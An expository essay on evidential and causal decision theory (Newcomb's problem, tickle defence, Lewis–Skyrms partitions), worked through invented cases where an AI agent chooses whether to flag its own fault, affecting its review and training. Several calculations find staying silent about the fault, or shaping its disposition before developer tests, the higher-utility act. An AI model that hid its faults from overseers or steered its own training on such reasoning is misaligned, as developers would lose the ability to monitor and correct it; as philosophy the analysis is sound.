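# Conditioning on an Act or Intervening on It: Expected Utility When an Agent's Choice Affects Its Own Monitoring and Training

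## Expected utility, causal graphs and two example cases

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. The usual advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, and in most situations the rival versions of the theory agree on which act that is. They disagree when an act is correlated with a good or bad fact that it doesn't cause. To compute an expected utility, the agent has to suppose that it performs the act and ask what would then be the case, and philosophers disagree about how it should do this. The agent might treat the act as evidence and revise its beliefs accordingly. It might follow the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, who weigh fixed hypotheses about what depends on what and treat the act as evidence only within each hypothesis. Or it might treat the act as set from outside and cut off from its usual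 causes, an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(A).

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. An act A usually leads to different outcomes in different states S of the world, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, each weighted by the probability of the state if the agent performs A:

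EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A & S)

The sum runs over a partition, a set of states of which exactly one obtains. The formula does not specify how to read the "if". One option is to read it as conditional probability. The probability of S conditional on A, written P(S | A), is P(S & A) divided by P(A), and it is defined whenever P(A) is not zero.

This reading often works well. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's course text, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She argues that, whether she is going to pass or fail, studying only means less fun, so she should not study. She overlooks that studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her without the fun and 5 with it, and failing is worth −8 without the fun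 and −2 with it. Studying then has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, compared with 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 for not studying.

But conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where landing heads is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although one toss doesn't affect the other. Evidence and influence support the same choice in the student's case, but they support different choices in Newcomb's problem, the standard example of such a conflict.

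### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this.

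| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schwarz's text assumes that utility is proportional to money and that the agent is 95 per cent confident of finding the million if it takes one box and 5 per cent confident if it takes both. With conditional probabilities, the expected utility of taking one box is 950,000 and that of taking both is 51,000. Yet in each column of the table the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Decision theorists call such an act dominant, because it does better in every state. Dominance was a bad guide for the student because her act influenced the state, but nothing the agent does now can change the state.

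Those who favour taking one box point out that nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Their opponents answer that the people who left with a thousand could not have won a million, because their opaque box was already empty when they chose. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds the case of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes, whatever the opaque one contained. Philosophers have debated the problem for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

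According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a case is Newcomb-like when an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does not causally promote. This does not require a near-perfect predictor. For example, tobacco companies once suggested that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. A smoker who believed this would see smoking as evidence of having the gene, but not as a cause of cancer. A causal graph shows what this case has in common with Newcomb's problem.

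### Causal graphs and common causes

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. Researchers have interpreted these graphs in several ways, which Dawid (2024) surveys in *What Is a Causal Graph?*. This section uses the interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), where an arrow from Y to Z means that Y is a direct cause of Z. This means that the value of Y makes some difference to Z by a route that passes through no other variable in the graph. Whether a cause counts as direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. A missing arrow means that there is no direct influence. The graphs here are also acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

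A fall in atmospheric pressure makes the mercury in a barometer drop and tends to bring a storm. The causal graph has one arrow from pressure to mercury and one from pressure to storm, but none between mercury and storm. Storms are still more frequent after the mercury drops than at other times, because pressure is a common cause of both.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this idea its exact form in a book that appeared in 1956, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), his conditions for C to be a common cause of A and B, besides C coming earlier, are these:

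- A is more probable given C than given the absence of C, and so is B.
- Given C, A and B are independent: P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).
- Given the absence of C, they are independent as well.

Reichenbach called this independence "screening off". Pressure screens off the mercury from the storm, meaning that once you know the pressure has fallen, the mercury adds no information about the weather. If the pressure falls and a faulty barometer stays high, a storm is just as likely as it would be with a working one.

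Together these conditions guarantee that A and B are correlated. In Reichenbach's example, two actors in a travelling company usually eat together. On one night in ten the food is bad, and then each falls ill with probability 0.8; on other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. Overall, each actor is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9 per cent of nights (0.17 squared). In fact both are ill on 7.3 per cent of nights, though neither infects the other.

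### Seeing an act and setting it

Someone who sees low mercury should expect a storm. Someone who pushes the mercury down by hand should not, because the hand has replaced the pressure as the cause of the reading. In the graph, the person who sets the mercury deletes the arrow that runs into it and leaves everything else alone. The probabilities follow. Before the change, the probability of any full combination of values is

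P(pressure) × P(mercury | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

Setting the mercury removes the middle factor. P(storm | do(mercury low)) is then P(storm | pressure) averaged over the ordinary probabilities of high and low pressure, which equals P(storm), the probability of a storm on any day. P(storm | mercury low) is higher.

People seem to grasp the difference without training in statistics. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four learning experiments on it. In one of the models used, a substance P in animals' blood raises the levels of H and X, X raises S, and P is high half of the time. An observer who finds H high can infer with certainty that P is high, and therefore that X and S are too. An experimenter who raises H by inoculation learns nothing about P, so the probability that S is high stays at 0.5. Participants had learned the strength of these links from observation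 alone, yet their predictions differed depending on whether someone had observed an event or produced it.

In *Causation and Decision Theory*, Pearl (2021) argues that a theory of choice needs to distinguish conditioning on an act from intervening on it. He argues that an agent who put plain conditional probabilities into the expected utility formula would tamper with barometers to prevent storms and avoid the doctor to make illness less probable. He thinks research on causal models has settled the matter. Others are less sure that an agent may treat its own choice as an outside intervention, and Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, look for assumptions that would justify doing so.

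Part of the difficulty is that do(A) is an operation on a model, and there may be no actual event that matches it. A randomised drug trial comes close to containing one, because a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so a patient's education and health insurance no longer influence whether they take it. An intervention event is an actual event that fixes an act independently of the act's other causes. The description of Newcomb's problem includes no such event. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, draws the graph of Newcomb's problem with the agent's disposition to take one box or two as a common cause of the choice and the prediction. A disposition here is a standing feature of an agent that makes one act more likely than another. The choice and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff, but there is no arrow between them. Without the payoff, this is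 the barometer graph with the disposition in place of the pressure.

### Two invented cases

People seldom meet anyone who can predict them this well. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems may meet such predictors often, because others can copy or inspect a system's source code or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer can also test a system at length before using it and keep training it afterwards. Some of the system's acts may then be self-affecting actions, meaning acts that may change how the agent is later monitored, trained or otherwise altered. For instance, an agent that reports its own error may be monitored more closely or retrained as a result.

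The two cases below and their numbers are invented. In each case, an AI agent notices a likely fault in itself and can either flag it or stay silent. The agent knows the numbers but not which of two background conditions holds, and it gives each condition a credence of one half.

In the **reviewer case**, the agent wants an expert to review its work. Expert review raises its utility by 100, and flagging lowers it by 10. The developer has already assigned the reviewer, based on earlier tests of whether the agent's disposition is forthcoming or reticent, and will not change the assignment.

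| | Forthcoming (0.5) | Reticent (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent flags | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that it already has an expert | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The utilities are 90 for a flag with an expert, −10 for a flag without one, 100 for silence with an expert, and 0 for silence without one.

The graph has an arrow from disposition to flag and another from disposition to reviewer. The second arrow represents the tests and the assignment that followed from them. Flag and reviewer each have an arrow to utility. No arrow joins flag and reviewer, and they are independent given the disposition. A forthcoming agent both flags and has an expert with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a reticent one with probability 0.01. The average over the two dispositions is 0.41. Flagging and having an expert each have an overall probability of 0.5, so the probability of both would be 0.25 if they were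 independent overall. They are therefore strongly correlated.

In this case, a test of the agent has already settled its monitoring, so the flag has no influence on who the reviewer is. The flag looks like a self-affecting action because agents that flag mostly do have expert reviewers, but it is at most evidence about whether the agent already has an expert reviewer.

In the **training case**, the agent wants its next training round to fix the fault. A fix has a utility of 100, and flagging the fault does not itself reduce utility. One of two training regimes, H1 or H2, is in force. The regime determines how a flag affects the next round, and it has also shaped the agent making the choice.

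| | H1 (0.5) | H2 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent flags | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a fix after a flag | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a fix after silence | 0.8 | 0.5 |

H1 could be a regime that drops flagged episodes from the training data, so that the fault usually survives, and H2 could be one that sends flagged episodes to people who write corrections. These details are only illustrative. The example assumes that within each regime the difference between the two fix probabilities is the causal effect of the flag, and that the flag and the fix have no common cause apart from the regime.

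In this graph, arrows run from the regime to the flag, from the regime to the fix, and from the flag to the fix. Only the fix has an arrow to utility. The arrow from the regime to the flag stands for a longer chain, in which the regime formed the agent's disposition and the disposition makes a flag more or less likely. Unlike the disposition, which screened off the flag from the reviewer, the regime does not screen off the flag from the fix, because flagging itself changes the chance of a fix.

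This flag is a self-affecting action in the full sense, but the agent does not know which way the effect runs. A flag lowers the chance of a fix by 0.6 under H1 and raises it by 0.4 under H2. Flagging cannot change the regime, but it is evidence about the regime, because agents trained under H2 flag four times as often as agents trained under H1. The case therefore isolates an uncertain effect on future training, in which the act that causes the effect is also evidence of what the effect will be.

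## The evidential view, which conditions on the act

The evidential view rates an act by how good an outcome the agent would expect after learning that it will perform that act. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, a recent defence of the view, Ahmed sums up its advice as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

### Jeffrey's formula

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the view its standard form in 1965. For an act A and a partition of states S, its evidential value is

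V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A & S)

When the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about, V(A & S) is the utility of that outcome. In a later text, *Decision*, Jeffrey calls V(A) the desirability of A and notes that it applies to any proposition. You can prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one without any control over the weather, and the formula rates acts in the same way.

The main argument for the formula is that an agent who wants good results should choose the act that makes them most probable. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* quotes the philosopher David Papineau, who writes that this advice "doesn't seem to need any further justification", since everybody wants it to be probable that they will get what they want. Schwarz's course text, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, adds that on Jeffrey's account of utility, V(A) is how desirable the act is to the agent. Anyone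 who rejects the evidential view therefore has to say that a rational agent sometimes picks the less desirable of two acts.

The formula also requires little. It contains no causal terms, which is an advantage if you think, as Bertrand Russell did, that the word "cause" is too confused to be useful in philosophy. It gives the same answer for every partition that is fine enough to determine what the agent cares about, so the outcomes themselves can serve as the states. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the agent can estimate the probabilities just by finding similar agents facing the same decision and recording what they observed, what they did and how they fared. Measuring the causal effect of the act would require an experiment that assigned acts at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen.

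### The value of a flag in the two cases

In the reviewer case, forthcoming agents flag nine times as often as reticent ones, so a flag raises the agent's credence that it is forthcoming from 0.5 to 0.9 and silence lowers it to 0.1. The probability of already having an expert follows:

P(expert | flag) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(expert | silence) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

With the utilities of the four outcomes, this gives

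V(flag) = 0.82 × 90 + 0.18 × (−10) = 72

V(silence) = 0.18 × 100 + 0.82 × 0 = 18

On the evidential view, flagging has the higher expected utility by 54 points. An expert is worth 100 points and is more probable by 0.64 given a flag, which adds 64 points, and flagging itself subtracts 10. The flag causes only the 10-point loss, because the 64 points come from treating the flag as evidence about an assignment that the developer has already made.

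The training case is closer. Suppose 1,000 agents have faced it, 500 under each regime, and their results match the stated probabilities exactly.

| | Under H1 | Under H2 | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed after a flag | 20 of 100 | 360 of 400 | 380 of 500 |
| Faults fixed after silence | 320 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 370 of 500 |

An evidential agent needs only the last column. A fix has a utility of 100, so V(flag) is 76 and V(silence) is 74. The agent can calculate these values without knowing that the two regimes exist.

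To see how much of it is news, work through the regimes. A flag raises the agent's credence in H2 from 0.5 to 0.8, and silence lowers it to 0.2:

V(flag) = 100 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 76

V(silence) = 100 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 74

If the agent had kept its credence at one half whichever act it chose, flagging would have come to 55 and silence to 65. Evidence about the regime adds 21 points to flagging and 9 to silence. Both figures rise because agents under each regime tend to choose the act that works there. Flagging gains more because its success depends more on the regime, and the extra 12 points outweigh silence's lead of 10. Unlike in the reviewer case, flagging does affect training here, but the figure of 76 combines that effect with evidence about a regime that was in force before the agent chose.

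### The tickle defence

Several philosophers liked the simplicity of Jeffrey's formula but thought that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. In the 1980s Ellery Eells and Huw Price argued that the formula is compatible with taking both boxes. A predictor has to base its prediction on something, such as the agent's inclination. If the agent can notice this inclination before choosing, it can condition on the inclination, and the choice then adds nothing to what it knows about the prediction. The inclination screens off the act from the prediction, as pressure screened off the mercury from the storm.

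The argument is known as the tickle defence, after the version about smoking. If a gene leads to smoking by causing a desire to smoke, the smoker can notice that desire, the "tickle", and already has evidence of the gene before lighting the cigarette, so lighting it provides no further evidence.

Jeffrey works through an example based on the statistician R. A. Fisher, who took the gene hypothesis seriously. People with the bad variant of the gene keep smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For people with the good variant, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. A smoker whose credence in having the bad variant is 0.3 should assign cancer a probability of 0.093 conditional on continuing and 0.025 conditional on quitting. With Jeffrey's utilities, quitting then has the higher expected utility by 1.8. But if the smoker becomes certain of which variant they have, the probability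 of cancer is the same whether they quit or not, and continuing is better by 4.2 with the bad variant and by 4.96 with the good one.

The same thing happens in the reviewer case if the agent has perfect knowledge of its disposition.

| | V(flag) | V(silence) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows it is forthcoming | 80 | 90 |
| Agent knows it is reticent | 0 | 10 |

Flagging is no longer correlated with the reviewer, so only the disutility of flagging remains. The evidential agent now stays silent, and it reaches this choice by conditioning on a common cause, with no causal term in its formula. Self-knowledge has a different result in the training case. If each regime produces its own disposition, an agent that knows its disposition also knows its regime before it acts. The regime still matters to its choice, so it will flag under H2, where flagging yields 90 and silence 50, and stay silent under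 H1, where silence yields 80 and flagging 20.

### Where self-knowledge runs out

Eells assumed that agents know their own beliefs and desires and choose on the basis of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis and John Pollock objected that decision theory should also advise agents who lack this knowledge or do not choose in this way. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know that its choice results from its beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism.

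The evidential view can favour flagging even when the agent has little doubt about itself. Forthcoming agents are rarely silent, so even an agent that was nearly certain it was forthcoming would take its own silence as a sign that it was not. If the agent in the reviewer case is 98 per cent sure that it is forthcoming, with the other numbers unchanged, V(flag) is about 79.8 and V(silence) about 77.6, so it still flags. At 99 per cent, V(flag) is about 79.9 and V(silence) about 83.3, so it stays silent.

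Even when an agent knows its inclination perfectly, its choice can still give it further evidence. Stern describes a subject in Newcomb's problem who learns that the predictor tracks both the subject's inclination and whether the subject follows through on it. In the reviewer case, the developer's tests might also pick up signs of whether a forthcoming agent will act out of character this time. Suppose a forthcoming agent has an expert with probability 0.95 if it is going to flag and 0.45 if it is not. Forthcoming agents as a group still have an expert nine times in ten. But an agent that is certain it is forthcoming now gets 85 for flagging and 45 for silence, so on the evidential view it should again flag.

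Although Papineau finds the evidential advice self-evident, he accepts that screening off does not always make it agree with the causal advice. Eells later proposed a version in which the correlation fades as the agent deliberates. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* replies that even if the correlation fades, such deliberation can settle on the wrong act. Eells's conclusion follows when the right act is dominant, but not every Newcomb-like case has a dominant act. Silence is dominant in the reviewer case, but neither act is dominant in the training case, so the tickle defence does not guarantee Eells's conclusion there.

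Jeffrey tried other repairs. In 1983 he proposed that a decision should be ratifiable, meaning that the chosen act should still have the highest expected utility by the probabilities the agent would have once it had finally decided. Flagging fails this test in the reviewer case if deciding to flag is as strong evidence as flagging itself. Having decided to flag, the agent would put the probability of an expert at 0.82, which gives silence an expected utility of 82 and flagging only 72. Silence passes, because an agent that had decided on silence would expect 18 from silence and 8 from flagging. But Jeffrey later reported that the test breaks down in certain cases, and he came to doubt that Newcomb problems are decisions at all. He wrote that the smoker who believes Fisher is "trying to discover how it is already made up", where "it" is the smoker's mind. He objected that such problems supply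 too much information, since the probabilities of states given acts and of acts given states together fix the probability of the act. The numbers in the reviewer case likewise imply that the agent flags with probability 0.5. Jeffrey's later position protects the formula by applying it to fewer problems, and it offers no advice to an agent that does face the reviewer case.

### Managing the news

Critics say that the evidential view has agents manage the news. In the reviewer case, the agent wants an expert but gives up 10 points for a sign that it has one. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* argues more narrowly that the mistake is managing the wrong kind of news, since the evidential view does not set apart good news about what nature has already provided. The 64 points in the flag's favour are news of that kind.

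Ahmed accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. He says an option matters for what it indicates, whether by causing it or by being a symptom of it. He thinks the opposing view depends on a flattering picture of choice, in which some part of the agent can act on the world without the world acting on it. In his view, our decision-making is as open to outside influence as our digestion. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that evidence from familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute.

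The best-known argument for the evidential view, which philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?", is that people who take one box nearly always leave richer. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells warns against concluding directly that taking one box is rational because it has the higher expected return. Expected return in this sense is just evidential value, so the argument would assume its conclusion. He thinks it works better as an inference to the best explanation, on which evidential agents end up richer because they receive better advice.

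Causal theorists explain the difference by what each agent was offered. Wells illustrates this with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Suppose a blue-eyed agent always takes one box and a green-eyed agent always takes both. The blue-eyed agent grows far richer even though it leaves $1,000 behind every time, but nobody would credit its strategy. Causal theorists say that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem are likewise rich because they tend to have the feature that the predictor rewards. The reviewer case has the same structure. Agents that flag average 72 and silent ones 18, but silent agents do better within each group, by 90 to 80 among forthcoming agents and by 10 to 0 among reticent ones.

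This answer commits causal theorists to saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational choices. The dialogue *Newcomb University* mocks the idea with electrical sockets that shock only the experts in shock avoidance, who put their fingers in. The supposedly irrational people keep their hands away and are unharmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can soften the point by calling it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, while still calling the act itself irrational. An agent that could make itself forthcoming before the developer's tests would likewise have good reason to do so, since forthcoming agents average 81 and reticent ones 9.

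Wells also turns the argument from riches against the evidential view. In his example, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, so paying wastes money. A predictor, assumed perfect for simplicity, has guessed whether the agent will pay and has set a light based on both the guess and the box's contents. The agent can look at the light for free or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

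If the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign that it holds the cheque, because when the agent is predicted to pay, the light comes on only if the cheque is there. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice. Paying also looks like better news when the light is off. An evidential agent foresees that it would waste the $3,000 either way, so it spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free. It loses $1,000 a round on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a round on average. The same fair coin fills the box for both agents, so worse opportunities don't explain the evidential agent's losses.

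## The Lewis–Skyrms view, which weighs causal hypotheses first

Philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem need a formula that excludes news about things the agent cannot change. Skyrms in 1980 and Lewis in 1981 each proposed one that keeps Jeffrey's V and changes only the weights the agent gives to the background possibilities.

### The partition formula

The agent starts with a partition of dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full hypothesis, which the agent cannot influence by its choice, about how outcomes depend on its acts. The agent rates an act within each K by its evidential value and then averages over the K's. The result is the act's partition value:

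U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K)

Cr(K) is the agent's present credence in K. Jeffrey's formula, written over the same partition, is

V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × V(A & K)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight V(A & K). Cr(K | A) is the credence the agent would have in K after learning that it performs A, and it exceeds Cr(K) whenever the act is a sign of K, even if the act does nothing to bring K about. Cr(K) is the same for every act, so indicating a favourable K doesn't raise an act's expected utility. V(A & K) is still an evidential value, but Rabinowicz (2009) points out in *Letters from Long Ago* that it takes K as given, which screens off whatever the act would have indicated about K.

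In the reviewer case, the agent cannot influence who its reviewer is, and the reviewer and the act together settle the utility. The two possible assignments can therefore serve as the K's:

U(flag) = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−10) = 40

U(silence) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

Silence now leads by 10 points, the amount the agent gives up by flagging. The evidential values were 72 for flagging and 18 for silence. Using the present credence removes the act's value as news, which had added 32 points to flagging and subtracted 32 from silence.

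In the training case the K's are the two regimes:

U(flag) = 100 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 55

U(silence) = 100 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 65

This verdict also reverses the evidential one, which favoured flagging by 76 to 74. Of the same 1,000 agents, 500 under each regime, 550 would have their faults fixed if all of them flagged, and 650 would if all of them stayed silent.

The second verdict is less secure than the first. In the reviewer case, silence is better than flagging whatever the agent's credences are. In the training case, if the agent's credence in H2 is q, flagging is worth 20 + 70q and silence 80 − 30q, so flagging is better once q is above 0.6. And q can change while the agent deliberates. If the agent becomes more than two-thirds sure that it will flag, it has enough evidence for H2 to raise q above 0.6, and flagging then has the higher expected utility.

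Rabinowicz notes that the view also requires every act to have some probability within every K, a condition known as positivity. Otherwise the agent would give no credence to some A and K together, and V(A & K) would be undefined. For example, if training under H1 had made flagging impossible, the value of a flag under H1 would be undefined. Lewis thought that a rational agent would never give such a combination zero credence, since absolute certainty amounts to a resolve never to change one's mind.

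### What Lewis and Skyrms put into K

Lewis's dependency hypotheses are maximally specific claims about how the things the agent cares about depend or don't depend causally on its present act. He expressed each hypothesis as a series of counterfactuals, one for each act, about what the chances would be. H1 is then the claim that if the agent were to flag, the chance of a fix would be 0.2, and if it were to stay silent, the chance would be 0.8.

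Skyrms's hypotheses are instead maximally specific descriptions of the factors that causally affect the outcome but are outside our influence when we decide. For Skyrms, H1 would be the regime itself, including its rule for filtering episodes and anything else about training that the agent can no longer change. These facts produce the dependence that Lewis's hypotheses describe.

Skyrms avoided counterfactuals because ordinary ones are ambiguous. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with someone who took both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. It sounds true to say, "If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have a million," but also, "If you had taken one box, it would still have been empty." Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice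 and what the choice influences. On the first reading, an agent that stayed silent in the reviewer case could conclude that it would have had an expert if it had flagged, and the 64 points of news would count again.

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, reports Lewis's argument that K is beyond the agent's influence. If the agent could influence which hypothesis was true, there would be a fuller hypothesis that described this influence along with everything else the agent could bring about. In the training case, for example, a flag might make the developer switch from H1 to H2, and the fuller hypothesis would include that switch. It would hold whatever the agent did, so it would be the real dependency hypothesis, and the agent would have no influence over it. The argument works only because Lewis's hypotheses are maximally specific.

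The difference between the two kinds of K usually has no effect on U. Gallow considers two partitions, one finer than the other. Suppose H2 came in two versions, one where the people who write corrections are in Dublin and one where they are in Nairobi, and a flag led to a fix with a chance of 0.9 in both. Skyrms might count two hypotheses where Lewis counted one. Each smaller cell has the same chances as the larger cell that contains it. If the agent sets its credences by those chances, an act has the same value in each smaller cell as in the larger one, and since the credences in the smaller cells add up to the credence in the larger, U stays the same.

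The result requires each partition, together with the act, to fix the chances. Gallow's formal definitions apply this requirement to the chances of every proposition, including the smaller cells. No real subdivision could meet it, because each smaller cell would need a chance of 1. The proof still works if the requirement covers only the chances of outcomes that settle everything the agent cares about, and Lewis's own hypotheses are about chances of roughly this kind.

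### How much a counterfactual has to settle

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a causal formula before Lewis and Skyrms did. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, he suggested replacing conditional probabilities with probabilities of counterfactuals, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. In their version, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that the outcome would result if the agent performed the act.

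This works when there is always a fact about which outcome would result. In the reviewer case there is, because the reviewer is already in place. But suppose, as Gallow does, that someone offers you a $100 bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you don't take the bet, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed. Both "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" then count as false, so each has probability zero and the bet has an expected utility of zero. The formula would permit taking a bet that is certain to lose at least $99.

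Lewis and Skyrms assume only a definite chance, so they can deal with the coin and with a regime under which a flag leads to a fix one time in five. Howard Sobel and James Joyce assume even less. Joyce asks you to imagine having one more child than you ever will, and to say what the objective chance is that she would become a dentist. He thinks the actual facts don't settle any answer.

Sobel and Joyce use a method called imaging. For each possible world, it moves the agent's credence in that world to worlds where the agent performs the act, in proportion to how likely each would be if the agent performed it. Conditioning works differently, because it discards the worlds where the agent does something else and scales up the rest. In the reviewer case the two methods give these results:

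| | Flag, expert | Flag, no expert | Silence, expert | Silence, no expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before choosing | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| After conditioning on a flag | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| After imaging on a flag | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging on flagging moves the 0.09 probability of silence with an expert to flagging with an expert, because flagging would not have changed the reviewer. It likewise moves the 0.41 probability of silence without an expert to flagging without one. The agent's credence in having an expert therefore stays at 0.5, and the expected utility of flagging is 40.

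Where there are definite chances, and imaging follows them, Sobel and Joyce's formula normally gives the same values as Lewis's. Rabinowicz describes an exception in which an agent is certain that an act has an even chance of producing some good result, but also has a hunch that the result will follow. Lewis's V(A & K) includes the hunch because it uses the agent's conditional credences, while Sobel's formula uses only the chance of one half, so an act can be the best option for Lewis but not for Sobel. Lewis had no firm view about such cases and considered them much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Rabinowicz argued that Lewis could not simply dismiss them as irrational, since he held that decision theory should advise agents on the basis of whatever beliefs they have.

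Lewis thought that causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Armendt counted four versions (Gibbard and Harper's, Skyrms's, Lewis's and Sobel's) and also found them much alike in spirit, but called the differences philosophically significant. Lewis's view is accurate enough for the reviewer and training cases, at least, because every version that applies gives the same numbers if the stated probabilities are chances and the agent has no hunches.

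### Hedden's objections

In 2023 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that counterfactual decision theory is a rival to causal decision theory and is better than it. His theory is essentially that of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, and by causal theorists he meant Lewis and Skyrms. Gallow replies that all these authors defend versions of one theory, and answers three objections.

One objection supposes that you want a window broken and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will deflect the first and break the window instead, but you will have wasted some effort. Hedden accepts that throwing is the wrong choice under every existing causal theory. He thinks this conflicts with the theory's guiding idea, which is to choose acts by how likely they are to cause good results, since your throw would cause the window to break. Gallow replies that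 your throw would cause the break without influencing whether the window breaks. Causal decision theory concerns influence, although Gallow concedes that its founders sometimes wrote loosely about effects.

Hedden also argues that a causal theorist must ignore the value of an act itself, because no act causes itself. In Gallow's example, someone wants a walk before dinner and cake at dinner, and the cook has already made either cake or jello. The walk and the cake are worth 2 each, and the person thinks cake and jello are equally likely. Lewis's formula gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 for walking and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for staying at home. It counts the walk because V is the value of the act and the hypothesis together. The 10 points lost by flagging in the reviewer case enter the sum in the same way.

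Determinism creates a harder case. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. If you are nearly certain of determinism, you expect to win $1 by taking A and lose $1 by taking B. Yet B leaves you $9 better off than A whether or not Q is true, and you can't control the initial state or the laws. Hedden concludes that causal decision theory wrongly tells you to take B.

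Gallow answers that Q and its negation are not dependency hypotheses. Lewis required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every available act, and you cannot take bet B in a world where Q is true. The theory's recommendation then depends on how one reads the counterfactuals. If the past would have been slightly different had you chosen differently, the theory recommends A. If the past would have been the same and the laws different, A is worth 11p − 10 and B is worth −1, where p is your credence that you will take A. The theory then recommends A only if p is above 9/11, so its advice depends on your prediction of your own choice, as in the training case. Some will find that advice odd, but Hedden's theory gives the same advice on the same reading of the counterfactuals, so the oddness is no reason to prefer his theory.

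Gallow's reply leaves a smaller disagreement. Hedden thinks that when there is no fact about which outcome would result, there is no fact about the chances either, and he would be willing to use imaging in such cases. That separates him from Lewis and Skyrms but aligns him with Sobel and Joyce, whom most philosophers count as causal decision theorists.

### Why the partition matters

V(A) comes out the same for any partition, but U(A) does not. The training case shows how much can depend on the choice:

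| Partition | U(flag) | U(silence) |
|---|---|---|
| H1 or H2 | 55 | 65 |
| A single cell containing every possibility | 76 | 74 |
| Fault fixed or not fixed | 75 | 75 |

With a single cell, Cr(K) is 1 and U(A) equals V(A). The agent can't influence which cell it is in, but the cell is too coarse, so the correlation between flag and regime stays inside V, where the formula can't remove it.

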